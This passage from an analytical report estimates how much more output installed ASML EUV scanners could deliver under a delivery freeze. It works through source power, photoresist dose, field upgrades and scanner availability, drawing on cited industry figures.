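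The target of 330 wafers per hour probably assumes faster stages as well as a stronger source. With 8.0 seconds of overhead per wafer, a 1,000 W source would give 296 wafers per hour. To reach 330, ASML would have to cut the overhead to 6.7 seconds, deliver 43% more light to the wafer through better optics, or combine smaller improvements in both. Tom's Hardware reports that the 1,000 W machine will have new wafer and mask stages, and new projection optics that transmit more light and could support over 450 wafers per hour. An ASML spokesperson told Heise that the scanner would need to move its masks faster. Storms (2025), an ASML speaker at an industry symposium, named stage performance, source power and optics transmission as the basis of the company's long-term EUV roadmap.

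ASML has improved power and mechanics together before. Hummler attributes the 3800E's gain of 60 wafers per hour over the 3600D to higher source power, while ASML gives more credit to the mechanics. Both probably contributed. If the 3600D had about 350 W, a level also listed on Maas and colleagues' roadmap, shorter exposure saved about 3.6 seconds per wafer and faster mechanics saved about 2.5 seconds.

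Reaching 400 to 500 wafers per hour depends even more on the stages. At 500 wafers per hour, each wafer takes 7.2 seconds in total, which is less than the estimated overhead of the 3800E, so no light source could achieve that speed on a scanner with today's mechanics.

### Tin, heat and electricity

More droplets per second mean more tin in the source chamber. Some of it lands on the collector mirror, which directly faces the plasma, and fast tin ions can permanently damage the mirror's coating. Hydrogen gas slows the ions and reacts with tin on the surface to form stannane, a gas that pumps can remove. Some of the stannane breaks down before the pumps remove it and leaves tin on the mirror again. In 2017, Fomenkov and colleagues reported collectors that had lasted for more than 100 billion pulses. A source firing continuously at 50,000 droplets per second reaches 100 billion pulses in 23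 days, and at 100,000 it would take less than 12.

The second shaping pulse may offset part of this. ASML's paper *Evolution of EUV light source architecture for continued advancements* attributes both better debris characteristics and higher conversion to its new way of forming the target. Collector wear slows the scanner long before the collector fails. If the collector lost 10% of its reflectivity to tin, a 3800E would slow from 220 to about 208 wafers per hour.

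Droplets also have to stay far enough apart, because each explosion pushes on the next droplet and can deform it before the laser hits it. At 70 metres per second and 50,000 droplets per second, the spacing is 1.4 millimetres. Keeping that spacing at 100,000 droplets per second would require 140 metres per second, above the range of 60 to 120 that Fomenkov and colleagues considered typical. Faster droplets need a higher gas pressure behind the nozzle.

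Heat builds up in the scanner too. Each wafer absorbs at most 25 joules at any source power before leaving the machine, although a stronger source delivers that energy faster. The mask and mirrors stay in place and absorb light during every exposure. As they warm, they expand and distort the pattern, which worsens overlay. Maas and colleagues list several countermeasures in the 3800E, including a more stable mask clamp and actuators that correct for mirror heating.

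The pellicle is the part most vulnerable to heat, because a film thin enough to transmit EUV light has little mass to absorb heat and sits in a near-vacuum that carries little away. Maas and colleagues expect the highest power levels to require new materials such as carbon nanotubes. Researchers at the Pohang Accelerator Laboratory in South Korea are testing how well nanotube pellicles transmit light and withstand heat, according to EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026). If suitable pellicles arrive late, chipmakers would have to run below full power or leave the mask unprotected and risk more defects.

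Electricity use depends on how much of the electricity becomes laser light and how much of the laser light becomes EUV light, according to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026). According to Heise, today's lasers deliver up to 40 kW of light to produce about 600 W of EUV. At the same ratio, a 1,000 W source would need about 67 kW of laser light, and several times that in electricity. The real increase should be smaller because, according to ASML, the higher droplet rate made the whole system more efficient.

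The laser maker TRUMPF has developed a more efficient carbon dioxide laser for ASML's planned rate of 100,000 pulses per second. It is also working on lasers with a wavelength of 2 micrometres, which its researchers and their partners expect to convert more than 20% of their electricity into light, according to the EUV Litho abstracts. The extra electricity would probably be a minor obstacle for a chipmaker that can't buy more scanners, because each additional wafer would be worth far more than the power needed to expose it.

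## Photoresists that need less light

A photoresist that needs a lower dose shortens exposure without a stronger light source, and a chipmaker could keep buying better resists after scanner deliveries stopped. But a lower dose brings fewer photons to each feature, which makes the pattern more random.

*More is not always better* (Holzmeier, van Setten and colleagues, 2026) defines a resist's sensitivity as the dose needed to switch its solubility. A more sensitive resist needs less light.

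### From photon to pattern

Each EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts (eV) of energy. When the resist absorbs one, the photon usually frees an electron with 65 to 80 eV, which knocks other electrons loose. These slower electrons cause most of the chemical reactions, within a few nanometres of where the photon was absorbed.

Most fabs use chemically amplified resists. These contain a polymer with side groups that acid can remove, and a photoacid generator, which releases a strong acid when exposed to light. Each acid molecule removes many side groups, one after another, which makes the polymer soluble. The resist also contains a quencher, which limits how far the acid spreads.

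Metal-oxide resists consist of clusters of tin and oxygen with carbon-based groups attached. EUV light breaks off these groups and leaves reactive sites on the tin, as Dorney, Pollentier and colleagues explain in *Fundamental Understanding of Exposure and Process Chemistry for Enhanced Lithography and Stability* (2025). A bake after exposure then links the sites into a dense network that the developer cannot dissolve. Because tin absorbs EUV light strongly and the film withstands etching well, the film can be thinner.

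Fabs normally spin a liquid resist onto the wafer. Dry-deposited resists are metal-oxide films grown from vapour, and some versions also develop without liquid, which keeps tall, narrow features from collapsing. The equipment maker Lam Research claims that its dry resist absorbs photons more efficiently and needs a lower dose. Semiconductor Engineering reports this claim without dose figures.

Strong absorption does not guarantee a sensitive resist. Holzmeier and colleagues tested a photoacid generator whose extra fluorine makes it absorb more EUV light. They exposed its vapour to 92 eV light and identified the charged fragments. Only 3.1% of the signal came from intact molecules, and none of the main ways the molecule broke up could lead to the required acid.

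### Counting photons

At a dose of 30 mJ/cm², about 20 EUV photons fall on each square nanometre. The same dose of the DUV light used in immersion scanners would contain 14 times as many photons, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024).

Photons arrive at random and follow Poisson statistics. If an area receives N photons on average, the typical deviation is √N, so the relative noise is 1/√N. Halving the dose halves N and raises the relative noise by about 41%.

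A contact hole is an opening that the fab later fills with metal to connect two layers. At a dose of 30 mJ/cm², about 8,100 photons fall on a hole measuring 20 by 20 nanometres. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them (an illustrative share), that is about 1,600 photons, with relative noise of 2.5%. At half the dose, it absorbs about 800, and the noise rises to 3.5%.

IRDS's *Lithography* (2022), a chapter of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, warns that defects are much more common than photon counts alone would predict. With noise of 3.5%, a hole would almost never receive 30% too few photons, even among billions of holes. But the position of the photons also matters. A gap in the wrong place can leave a plug of resist that blocks the hole, and stray reactions between two holes can open a path that merges them.

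Smaller patches show the risk better. *The Challenge of Working with EUV Doses* (Chen, 2021) uses a patch of 5 by 5 nanometres, to match the blur in the resist. With the same illustrative absorption, such a patch absorbs about 100 photons at 30 mJ/cm² and 50 at half that dose. The noise rises from 10% to 14%, but a shortfall of 30% or more becomes over ten times as likely. One underexposed patch may not ruin a hole, but several next to each other can. The resist adds more randomness because its ingredients are unevenly spread at this scale.

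Resist makers face a trade-off between resolution, line roughness and sensitivity. If each photon changes a larger volume of resist, fewer photons are needed to join those volumes up, but the edges blur and the resist can't print such fine features.

*Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2024) estimates this effect by dividing a 20-nanometre-thick film into small blocks that each absorb one photon. On its assumptions, blocks 2 nanometres wide need a dose of about 6 mJ/cm², and blocks 1 nanometre wide need about 47 mJ/cm². Controlling photon noise may require a higher dose.

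Higher absorption avoids part of the trade-off. A resist that absorbs 40% of the light at 15 mJ/cm² captures as many photons as one that absorbs 20% at 30 mJ/cm², so its photon noise is no worse. A resist that needs less light because each photon triggers more chemical reactions has more noise. Two resists with the same sensitivity can therefore differ greatly in defects.

### Real doses and real speeds

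Published doses come mostly from demonstrations and projections, so they only suggest what production lines use. Chen reported in 2021 that TSMC had given target doses of 30 to 45 mJ/cm² in a patent application and had acknowledged that these were too low to prevent defects and roughness. The 2022 roadmap cites ASML results of 50 mJ/cm² for lines 13 nanometres wide and 60 mJ/cm² for contact holes whose centres are 40 nanometres apart. SemiWiki, an industry website, used 80 mJ/cm² for holes with the same spacing, based on ASML slides from 2021. The difference may come from better resists or a stricter defect target.

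The table extends the previous section's estimate for the NXE:3800E to higher doses, keeping the source at 500 W and the overhead at 8.0 seconds per wafer.

| Dose (mJ/cm²) | Exposure time per wafer | Wafers per hour | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 s | 220 | 100% |
| 45 | 12.6 s | 175 | 79% |
| 60 | 16.8 s | 145 | 66% |
| 80 | 22.4 s | 118 | 54% |
| 100 | 28.0 s | 100 | 45% |

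SemiWiki separately estimates that doses above 100 mJ/cm² bring throughput below 100 wafers per hour at 500 W, which agrees with the last row.

Doses like these could explain most of the gap between rated speeds and Patel's podcast figure of 75 wafers per hour. By the same method, a 3600D with a 350 W source would process about 104 wafers per hour at 60 mJ/cm². If it were busy for 80% of its available time, it would average 83 wafers per hour.

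Doses have been rising as features shrink. The roadmap projected that they would roughly triple over four nodes, and IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) found this projection on track. Tripling at that rate means an increase of about 32% per node, or 10% a year at the roadmap's pace of one node every three years. The 2024 paper on EUV's limits forecasts doses near or above 100 mJ/cm² soon.

The required dose rises because features are shrinking. A feature 20% narrower in both directions has 36% less area, so it needs a 56% higher dose to receive the same number of photons. The roadmap rounds this to 50%. The threefold increase it projects is slower than this scaling implies, partly because it already assumes that resists will improve.

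A better resist would therefore add more output under a freeze if chipmakers stayed on their current node than if they moved to a finer one, where much of the improvement would only limit the rise in dose. A 3800E that processed 145 wafers per hour at 60 mJ/cm² would slow to about 120 if the next node needed 32% more light.

### Attempts to lower the dose

The steering committee of an international EUV conference ranked the combination of resolution, sensitivity and random defects as its top concern every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Itani (2025), in *Conference Report*. Researchers have still found several ways to lower the dose, some without changing the resist.

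In February 2026, the Belgian research centre imec reported that extra oxygen during the bake after exposure makes metal-oxide resists more sensitive. Its researchers used a tool that keeps the wafer away from cleanroom air and bakes it in a chosen gas mixture. Raising oxygen from the normal 21% to 50% made the resist 15 to 20% more sensitive, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unlocks lever for EUV dose reduction* (2026). The trend appeared in both a simplified model resist and commercial ones.

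*Unraveling Dose Reduction in Metal Oxide Resists via Post-Exposure Bake Environment* (Nenni, 2026) reports a larger reduction of 25 to 30%, and subtler effects in commercial resists. The starting points may differ, since one of the paper's comparisons begins with no oxygen. In a separate test, the researchers changed the atmosphere during the wait before the bake and during the bake itself, and found that the change during the bake had the larger effect.

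Both accounts describe photo-speed, which imec measured as dose-to-gel, the dose at which half the film's thickness remains after development. Dose-to-gel shows how readily the resist hardens, but a fab also needs to know how many holes or lines fail.

Using oxygen in the bake to lower the dose could increase failures, because the oxygen acts after exposure and cannot replace the lost photons. A dose 15 to 20% lower would raise relative photon noise by 8 to 12%. The defect rate might not rise if oxygen also made the chemistry more uniform, but confirming this would require tests on printed features. At a starting dose of 60 mJ/cm², a 20% cut would raise a 3800E's throughput from 145 to about 168 wafers per hour, or 16%.

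Changing the layer beneath the resist has produced a larger cut in dose. Chen's *EUV Resists are Getting Exposed by More than EUV Light* reports that the equipment maker Tokyo Electron used this method to reduce the dose for lines at 28 nanometre pitch from 81.4 to 42.6 mJ/cm². Light that passes through the resist frees electrons in the underlayer, and some of these help to expose the resist from below. This uses photons that would otherwise be wasted, so it may add less noise than increasing the number of chemical reactions per photon. On the 3800E, the lower dose would increase throughput for that chip layer by about 55%. However, Tokyo Electron's figures are for dose-to-size, the dose that prints lines at the intended width, and do not measure defects.

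Other experiments, also on lines at 28 nanometre pitch, did check defects. Researchers tried changing the resist, underlayer, bake and development, and adding a step that smooths the pattern after exposure. They cut the dose by up to 26% with comparable roughness and defectivity, and simulations suggested that changes to the mask could cut it by a further 12%. A 26% cut from 60 mJ/cm² would raise throughput by about 21%. These experiments are much better evidence for extra output than a photo-speed test, although contact holes may respond differently, and a research line makes far fewer wafers than a production fab.

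Results for metal-oxide resists on High-NA scanners mostly concern resolution. In February 2025, imec reported electrical yields above 90% for metal lines at 20 nanometre pitch, using test structures designed to reveal random defects. Later that year it printed gaps of 13 nanometres between the ends of such lines, according to Semiconductor Digest. These results show that metal-oxide resists can make very fine working patterns, but not that they need a lower dose. In a statement published by I-Connect007, imec described lowering the dose with minimal effect on random failures as an ongoing effort.

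Metal-oxide resists do not always need less light. Semiconductor Engineering notes that traditional versions can require higher doses, despite their strong absorption. Baking does not always help. *A High-Resolution EUV Zinc-Oximate Resist* (Chen, Holzmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports that heating a zinc-based resist broke bonds indiscriminately and did not improve the pattern.

### The cost of changing a working process

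A more sensitive resist increases output only if yield does not fall too much. In the example of a 20% dose cut, the scanner completes 16% more passes, but a 14% drop in the share of working chips would cancel the gain. On a wafer with 20 EUV layers, losing an additional 0.7% of chips per layer would cause that drop.

A chipmaker also has to requalify the process by showing that the changed layer still meets its targets for size, alignment and defects. The work may extend to the masks. Mask designers use software to adjust the shapes on a mask so that the wafer receives the intended pattern, and they normally calibrate the software on wafers printed with the chosen resist and etching process. *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) says that getting from a newly accepted scanner to usable masks traditionally takes many months. A new resist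 on a familiar scanner could require some of the same work, repeated for each layer that changes.

Dorney and colleagues note that features printed with metal-oxide resists can drift in size with humidity and with the time a wafer waits between steps. This sensitivity has limited the use of these resists in volume production. Controlling the air can reduce or even suppress the drift, but a fab may need new equipment to do so.

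Patel and Koch conclude that metal-oxide resists offered too little benefit to justify switching on existing nodes. They expect the resists to enter production with High-NA, on a few critical layers. A freeze would strengthen the case for switching sooner, since each extra wafer would be worth more.

If chipmakers cut doses by 20 to 26% over three years on layers that now need 60 mJ/cm², with no loss of yield, throughput on those layers would grow by about 5 to 7% a year. That growth would then stop. Average growth across the scanner fleet would be lower if many layers already ran near 30 mJ/cm² or stayed on their old process.

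## Upgrading scanners already in the fab

A field upgrade makes an installed scanner faster than it was when it left ASML, while a repair only restores lost speed. Replacing a tin-stained collector with a clean one of the same design is a repair. It would be an upgrade if the new collector reflected more light than the original. In the output identity, repairs support availability and upgrades raise wafers per hour.

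Refurbishment usually means rebuilding a used machine and selling it to another owner, which moves capacity from one fab to another. According to Tom's Hardware, eight of the 121 lithography systems of all kinds that ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026 were refurbished. A new model such as the NXE:3800F is a separate machine that needs its own floor space. A freeze would stop its delivery, but chipmakers could keep buying upgrades unless the agreement covered those too.

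### What the packages change

An upgrade package can shorten exposure by putting more light on the wafer, or shorten the overhead by moving the wafer faster. More light generally requires new parts in the source, such as a stronger drive laser (which heats the tin), a faster droplet generator or a better collector. Faster movement may require different stages or a different wafer handler. Software controls the timing of all these parts, so new software can improve their performance if their designers left some margin.

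Much of the upgrade business is now "software led", Dassen said in the July results interview published by ASML (2026). Software upgrades take little machine time, and customers get the extra output immediately. In StatementDog's transcript of the July call with analysts, Dassen said gross margin beat ASML's forecast mainly because of very profitable parts of the installed base business. That is consistent with strong software sales, since software costs almost nothing to copy.

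Raising a 3800E from 220 to 230 wafers per hour requires saving 0.7 seconds per wafer. Given the 8.0-second overhead estimated earlier, this would take either about 9% more source power or 7 milliseconds less on each of the 96 fields. Software could plausibly do either. For example, if a source holds back 30% of its power to even out its pulses, better control that cut the reserve to 24% would increase usable power by 9%.

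The table gives the fastest known upgrade for each model at 30 mJ/cm².

| Installed model | Wafers per hour when new | Fastest known upgrade | Gain | Machine time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B and 3400C | 112 and 135 | 160 | 19% if fitted to a 3400C | Not found | Not found |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 185, at ASML's own site | 16% | Not found | Not found |
| NXE:3800E, first configuration | 195 | 230 | 18% | Not found | Not found |
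| NXE:3800E, full specification | 220 | 230 | 5% | Little, but no hours given | Not found |

The price of a new scanner gives a rough idea of what an upgrade might be worth. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts a 3800E at about $180 million, and The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* puts current EUV machines at $200 million. ASML's third-quarter EUV sales averaged $270 million per machine, though that may include some High-NA systems. Dividing these prices by 230 wafers per hour gives $0.8 million to $1.2 million for each wafer per hour. At that rate, the 25 wafers per hour that a 3600D can gain would be worth $20 million to $30 million.

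Actual upgrade prices could differ a lot from that, though throughput is probably the right basis. Dassen told analysts that customers have historically paid for higher throughput and received better imaging and overlay for free. Under a freeze, chipmakers couldn't buy a new scanner instead of an upgrade. ASML sets prices by the value to the customer, so it could charge considerably more.

### How far each model can go

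ASML offers upgrades for every version of its Low-NA scanners, Christophe Fouquet said on the July call. Judging by the table above, an upgrade usually gives a scanner most of the speed gained in the next generation. An upgraded 3400 at 160 wafers per hour matches a new 3600D, and an upgraded 3600D at 185 comes within about 5% of the first 3800Es. The upgraded 3600D is still 20% slower than a 3800E at 230.

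Closing that gap with a stronger source alone would be difficult. If the 3600D has a 350 W source and its optics pass the same share of light as the 3800E's, its overhead is about 10.5 seconds per wafer, compared with 8.0 for the 3800E. The following speeds assume that only source power changes.

| Source power | 3600D, wafers per hour | 3800E, wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 350 W | 160 | 180 |
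| 500 W | 190 | 220 |
| 600 W | 206 | 241 |
| 1,000 W | 245 | 296 |

By this method, a 3600D needs a source of about 470 W to process 185 wafers per hour. ASML reached that speed in late 2022 and had a 500 W prototype source that year, so the estimate is at least plausible. Processing 230 wafers per hour would take about 820 W, well above the 600 W of today's strongest industrial source.

The alternative is to fit a 3600D with the 3800E's faster bottom module, which the High-NA scanners also use, according to Tom's Hardware. This would mean replacing much of the lower part of the machine and realigning the rest to it. ASML has announced no such conversion. A 3600D can therefore approach the speed of the earliest 3800Es, but probably not that of the current ones.

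Fabs that use high doses would gain more from a power upgrade than the rated speeds suggest. At 60 mJ/cm², increasing power from 350 W to 470 W would raise a 3600D's throughput from 104 to 127 wafers per hour, a gain of 21%, compared with 16% at 30 mJ/cm². Faster stages would help less at high doses, because overhead takes up a smaller share of the time when exposures are long.

ASML expected to sell almost all of its last 3600Ds in 2026, with perhaps one or two left for 2027. If deliveries stopped at the start of 2027, some 3600Ds in the fleet would be nearly new, and their owners would have many years to benefit from an upgrade. The newest 3800Es have less room for improvement, because Dassen said that all those shipped in the second half of 2026 would be configured for 230 wafers per hour, the fastest known upgrade.

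It is less clear whether a 3800E could be upgraded to a 3800F. On the July call, Susquehanna analyst Mehdi Hosseini told ASML's executives that the two models have very similar base systems, and asked how customers would choose between upgrading a 3800E and buying a 3800F. Fouquet replied that customers want as much as possible of both. Dassen added that customers can mix the two models in a fab and will simply see a faster machine. Neither answer confirms that ASML will sell an upgrade from the 3800E to the 3800F.

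A 3800E with unchanged mechanics would need a source of about 710 W to match the 3800F's 260 wafers per hour. With a 600 W source, ASML would also have to cut the overhead per wafer from 8.0 to about 6.9 seconds, or get more of the light to the wafer. If the 3800F is faster mainly because of source parts and software, upgrades could probably give existing 3800Es much of the gain. This would be much harder if the gain depends on new stages or optics.

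A freeze would also change ASML's incentives. At present, an upgrade that made a 3800E as fast as a 3800F could make the new model less appealing, although demand is so strong that this hardly matters. If ASML could not deliver new EUV scanners, upgrades would be one of the few ways it could still earn money from its scanner research. It would then have good reason to adapt as much of the 3800F as possible to older machines.

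ASML has not said whether it will offer the 1,000 W source as a retrofit. In Evertiq's account of the demonstration, van Gogh describes what customers could do with each machine by 2030 but does not specify whether he means new or existing scanners. A retrofit would need a faster droplet generator, a laser system that can deliver the extra pulse, and a way to handle more tin and heat. By the estimate above, it would raise a 3800E's throughput from 230 to 296 wafers per hour, or 29%, and a 3600D's from 185 to 245, or 32%. Pellicles and mirrors that cannot withstand the heat would reduce these gains.

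Such a retrofit would come late anyway, because ASML plans to have 1,000 W sources in production only around 2030. Jacobs, in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*, also expects stronger sources to take years to deploy fully. The roadmap published by Tom's Hardware is slower than van Gogh's target, with an NXE:4200G at 300 or more wafers per hour in 2030 or 2031 and an NXE:4200H at 330 in 2032 or 2033. If a freeze began in 2027, chipmakers would probably have only smaller upgrades for at least the first three years.

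### Demand in 2026

ASML reports service and upgrade sales together as Installed Base Management. These sales have risen quickly, and in 2026 they exceeded the company's guidance in each of the first three quarters.

| Quarter | Installed base sales | Compared with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | €2.0 billion | Within guidance |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | €2.1 billion | Not found |
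| First quarter of 2026 | €2.5 billion | Slightly above |
| Second quarter of 2026 | €2.8 billion | Almost €300 million above |
| Third quarter of 2026 | €3.3 billion | About €400 million above |

The 2025 figures come from results interviews that ASML published in October 2025 (ASML, 2025) and January 2026, and the early 2026 figure comes from its April interview (ASML, 2026). ASML attributed the second-quarter surprise to upgrades, and Tom's Hardware also gives upgrades as the main reason for the third-quarter surprise.

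The first three quarters of 2026 total €8.6 billion, already more than the €8.2 billion for all of 2025. If the fourth quarter only equals the third, growth for the year will be about 45%. In July, ASML forecast growth of more than 30%.

These totals include service and work on DUV machines as well as EUV upgrades. The EUV fleet grew by about a fifth between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, which allows a rough adjustment for service. If the whole €2.0 billion had grown at that pace, it would have reached €2.4 billion. The remaining €0.9 billion would then come from higher upgrade sales, higher prices and more service per machine. That amount equals the price of about four to six new EUV scanners, but ASML does not disclose how much of it came from EUV.

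Chipmakers are buying upgrades because they cannot add machines fast enough. Scanners need cleanrooms, halls with filtered air that take years to build and equip, and chipmakers have little free space in their existing ones. New EUV scanners are also nearly sold out through 2027, according to The Business Times. An upgrade takes up no extra floor space and doesn't require waiting for a new machine. Jacobs says some chipmakers have also delayed High-NA because of its cost and want to get more from their existing scanners, which ASML's upgrades help them do.

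Fouquet said on the July call that new scanners are going to 2 nanometre lines and later to 1.4 nanometres, while many of the upgrades are for earlier nodes. ASML said in its July interview that customers were trying to add a lot of capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nanometres because of AI demand. Upgrading an older scanner can therefore directly increase the output of AI chips, even if the machine is unsuited to the newest node.

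Fouquet expects strong demand for upgrades to last through 2027 and mostly beyond. Customers have asked ASML to speed up its work on upgrades, and it plans new ones for 2027 and 2028. Demand might still ease once chipmakers have more space. Tammy Qiu, an analyst at Berenberg, suggested on the call that cleanroom shortages had favoured upgrades in 2026 and that more room would become available in 2027 and 2028. Under a freeze, however, new cleanrooms would not reduce demand for upgrades, because chipmakers would have no new EUV scanners to put in them.

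### What limits the pace

Upgrades that need new hardware cost production time. The machine stops while engineers fit the parts, and the fab then has to check that it still prints correctly. A simple formula shows how long the owner needs to make up for the lost wafers:

**Days to recover lost output = days of downtime ÷ proportional gain in speed**

Suppose, for illustration, that upgrading a 3600D to 185 wafers per hour stops it for two weeks. With a 16% gain, the scanner would take about 90 days to recover the lost output. A 3800E upgraded from 220 to 230 would take about 310 days to recover from a two-week stop, so a gain that small makes sense mainly as a software upgrade. After a one-day stop, the 3800E would recover the lost output in 22 days.

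Even a profitable upgrade can therefore add little output in its first year. If a chipmaker upgraded all of its 3600Ds over the course of a year, with two weeks of downtime each, their combined output would rise by about 4% that year. The full 16% gain would come the year after. Doing the work during planned maintenance would reduce the lost output, and a chipmaker with idle scanners could shift wafers to them.

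ASML also has limited parts and staff. Hardware upgrades and new scanners probably compete for some of the same lasers, optics and source modules, and Jacobs notes that a single missing component can stall a scanner's assembly. The company is expanding its field teams and spending more on hiring and training, but labour is short in the Netherlands. A freeze would relieve part of this shortage. ASML is preparing to build about 85 Low-NA scanners in 2027, and the engineers who would have installed them could fit upgrades instead. Suppliers could also make more upgrade parts, although switching production to parts for older models would take time.

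The rest of the production line also limits capacity growth. Older fabs may reach this limit sooner because they lack space, which makes upgrades attractive but leaves little room for more etching machines. Jacobs notes that customers need to secure more electric power too.

Immersion scanners are less likely to hold chipmakers back for long. A 3 nanometre wafer goes through many more DUV exposures than EUV ones, so faster EUV scanners soon create more work for the DUV machines. But ASML also sells upgrades for every version of its immersion scanners, and a freeze on EUV deliveries alone would not stop it from shipping new immersion scanners. Its next model for critical layers will process 330 wafers per hour, up from 295 for the current NXT:2100i.

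## Availability and utilization of installed scanners

A faster scanner adds no output while it is broken, being serviced or waiting for wafers. In 2022, the world's EUV scanners made only 28% of the exposure passes they would have made running nonstop at their rated speed. Chipmakers could recover some of this lost output without new scanners, but how they do so depends on whether the machines were out of service or were working but had no wafers to expose.

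### How the industry counts equipment time

The usual method for measuring availability and utilization is the SEMI E10 standard. Pomorski's *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification* dates the standard to 1986. The trade association SEMI describes it as a set of six mutually exclusive states, so each hour of a machine's life counts once. The table applies these states to an EUV scanner over one week, using illustrative hours for a fab that runs around the clock.

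| E10 state | What it covers on a scanner | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Exposing production wafers | 118 |
| Productive | Rework: exposing wafers again after a faulty first attempt | 3 |
| Standby | Waiting for wafers, masks or staff | 20 |
| Engineering | Test wafers for new resists, masks or settings | 10 |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned service | 9 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Failures and repairs | 8 |
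| Nonscheduled time | Factory closed | 0 |
| Total | | 168 |

Uptime is the sum of productive, standby and engineering time, here 151 hours. The three measures of a scanner's performance follow from it:

**Availability = uptime ÷ total time** = 151 ÷ 168 = 90%

**Utilization = productive time ÷ uptime** = 121 ÷ 151 = 80%

**Operating efficiency = time that the good wafers would take at full speed ÷ total time** = 118 ÷ 168 = 70%

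Full speed means the fastest the scanner can go at the fab's own dose. The 70% operating efficiency is for a scanner that always runs that fast. If tin had dimmed the collector by 10%, the scanner would run about 5% slower and its operating efficiency would drop to 66%, with no change in availability or utilization.

Published figures don't always use these definitions. INFICON, which makes software for fabs, notes that E10's states do not define "availability". For production staff, it reports manufacturing time, which is productive plus standby time and excludes engineering time. INFICON's *Improve Fab Cycle Time by Tracking the Right Equipment Reliability Metrics* divides productive time by manufacturing time to get utilization. By that method, the same week has 84% availability and 86% utilization. The product is 72% under either method, so a forecast can use either one as long as both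 numbers come from the same method.

### What stops an EUV scanner

The light source is the main cause of scanner downtime. *Preparing for EUV Lithography in High Volume Manufacturing* (Turkot, 2017) reported that it was the largest contributor at Intel, and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the same of the NXE:3400. *Laser-produced plasma source productivity* (Hosler) modeled that machine with 10% scheduled and 10% unscheduled downtime, nearly all from the source. Downtime from the scanner itself, the track (which coats and develops the wafers) and mask handling reduced the modeled availability to 73%.

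Collector mirrors have improved the most. In 2016 they lost about 0.5% of their reflectivity per billion pulses and lasted around three months, according to *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM* (Fomenkov, 2016). By 2021 they lost 10% over 200 billion pulses, or 0.05% per billion, according to *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* (Chen). The rate of loss fell tenfold while source power in the field roughly tripled. ASML researchers have since described work towards a trillion pulses in abstracts published by SPIE, an optics society. At 60,000 pulses per second, a trillion would take 193 days of continuous firing.

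Replacing the collector also takes less time. The NXE:3400C's modular design cut a mirror replacement from 48 hours to between 8 and 10, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. A quicker swap helps twice, because the fab can afford to change the mirror before it gets very dirty:

**Share of output lost ≈ swap time ÷ interval between swaps + half the slowdown reached by the end of the interval**

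Suppose a scanner loses 5.5% of its speed in 46 days, which is roughly what Chen's figures would mean for a 3800E. If swapping the collector takes 48 hours, output is highest with 58 days between swaps, and the scanner loses 6.9% of its output. With a 9-hour swap, the best interval is 25 days and the loss is 3.0%. The faster swap therefore raises output by about 4%. Collectors are expensive, so a real fab would probably wait longer between swaps and gain somewhat less.

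The droplet generator also needs regular replacement. *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018) reports that by late 2018 it lasted more than 700 hours on average in the field, and that ASML had cut its maintenance time to less than a third. At 700 hours, a scanner running continuously needs about 12 changes a year. ASML later added an automated tin supply, which removes one reason to stop the scanner.

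The drive laser sends each pulse through four amplifiers in a row, so a fault in any of them can stop the light. If each worked 99% of the time and failed independently, the chain would work about 96% of the time. Maas and colleagues report that before shipping the 3800E, ASML ran its laser, droplet generator and source vessel for thousands of hours to find weak parts.

The EUV source vessel holds hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, so technicians must break the vacuum to work inside it and restore it afterwards. Hosler lists faults in the hydrogen supply and exhaust treatment as causes of unplanned stops, and emptying the tin catch as planned service. The 3800E has a new system for managing tin, but ASML has not said how much downtime it saves.

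### Availability since 2016

ASML's High-NA scanners have repeated much of the Low-NA family's early history, but faster. Fleet availability was 84% in July 2026, and ASML aims for 90% in the fourth quarter and 93% in the longer term (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). The figures in the table below come from different samples and averaging periods, so small differences between rows mean little.

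| Date | Scanners | Availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2016 | Five Low-NA machines, best four weeks of each | 75–85% | Fomenkov |
| Early 2017 | NXE:3350B | Over 75% | Turkot |
| March 2018 | NXE:3400B | 40% | Fomenkov |
| November 2018 | NXE:3400B, four-week average | 70–80% | Fomenkov |
| 2019 | Low-NA, 13-week average | About 75% | AnandTech |
| Mid-2021 | Low-NA, range | 75–95% | Chen |
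| 2022 | Low-NA | A little under 90% | SemiWiki |
| Early 2026 | High-NA | Over 80% | 業績會第一現場 |
| July 2026 | High-NA | 84% | van Gerven |
| October 2026 | High-NA | Approaching 90% | Tom's Hardware |

Low-NA scanner availability fell sharply when ASML introduced the 3400B, then recovered, so a new model can temporarily lower the fleet average. A freeze on deliveries would end these dips. In November 2018, Fomenkov presented a plan to reach 88% availability by the end of that year and a roadmap to 95% availability for 95% of the fleet. If the 2022 figure is a fair guide, availability reached 88% years later than planned.

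There is little public data on the availability of Low-NA scanners after 2022. Today's fleet is probably available 90% to 95% of the time, since the best machines had reached 95% by 2021 and ASML's long-term goal for High-NA is 93%.

### The headroom in availability

Raising availability from 90% to 95% adds 5.6% to output, because 95 ÷ 90 = 1.056. Spread over three years, that is 1.8% a year. Perfect availability would add 11.1%, the most that higher availability can add.

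Each increase in availability is harder to achieve than the last. A scanner with 90% availability is down for 876 hours a year, and reaching 95% means halving that. Halving it again, to 219 hours, adds only another 2.6% to the hours available. If the fleet already averages 93%, going to 95% adds 2.2%.

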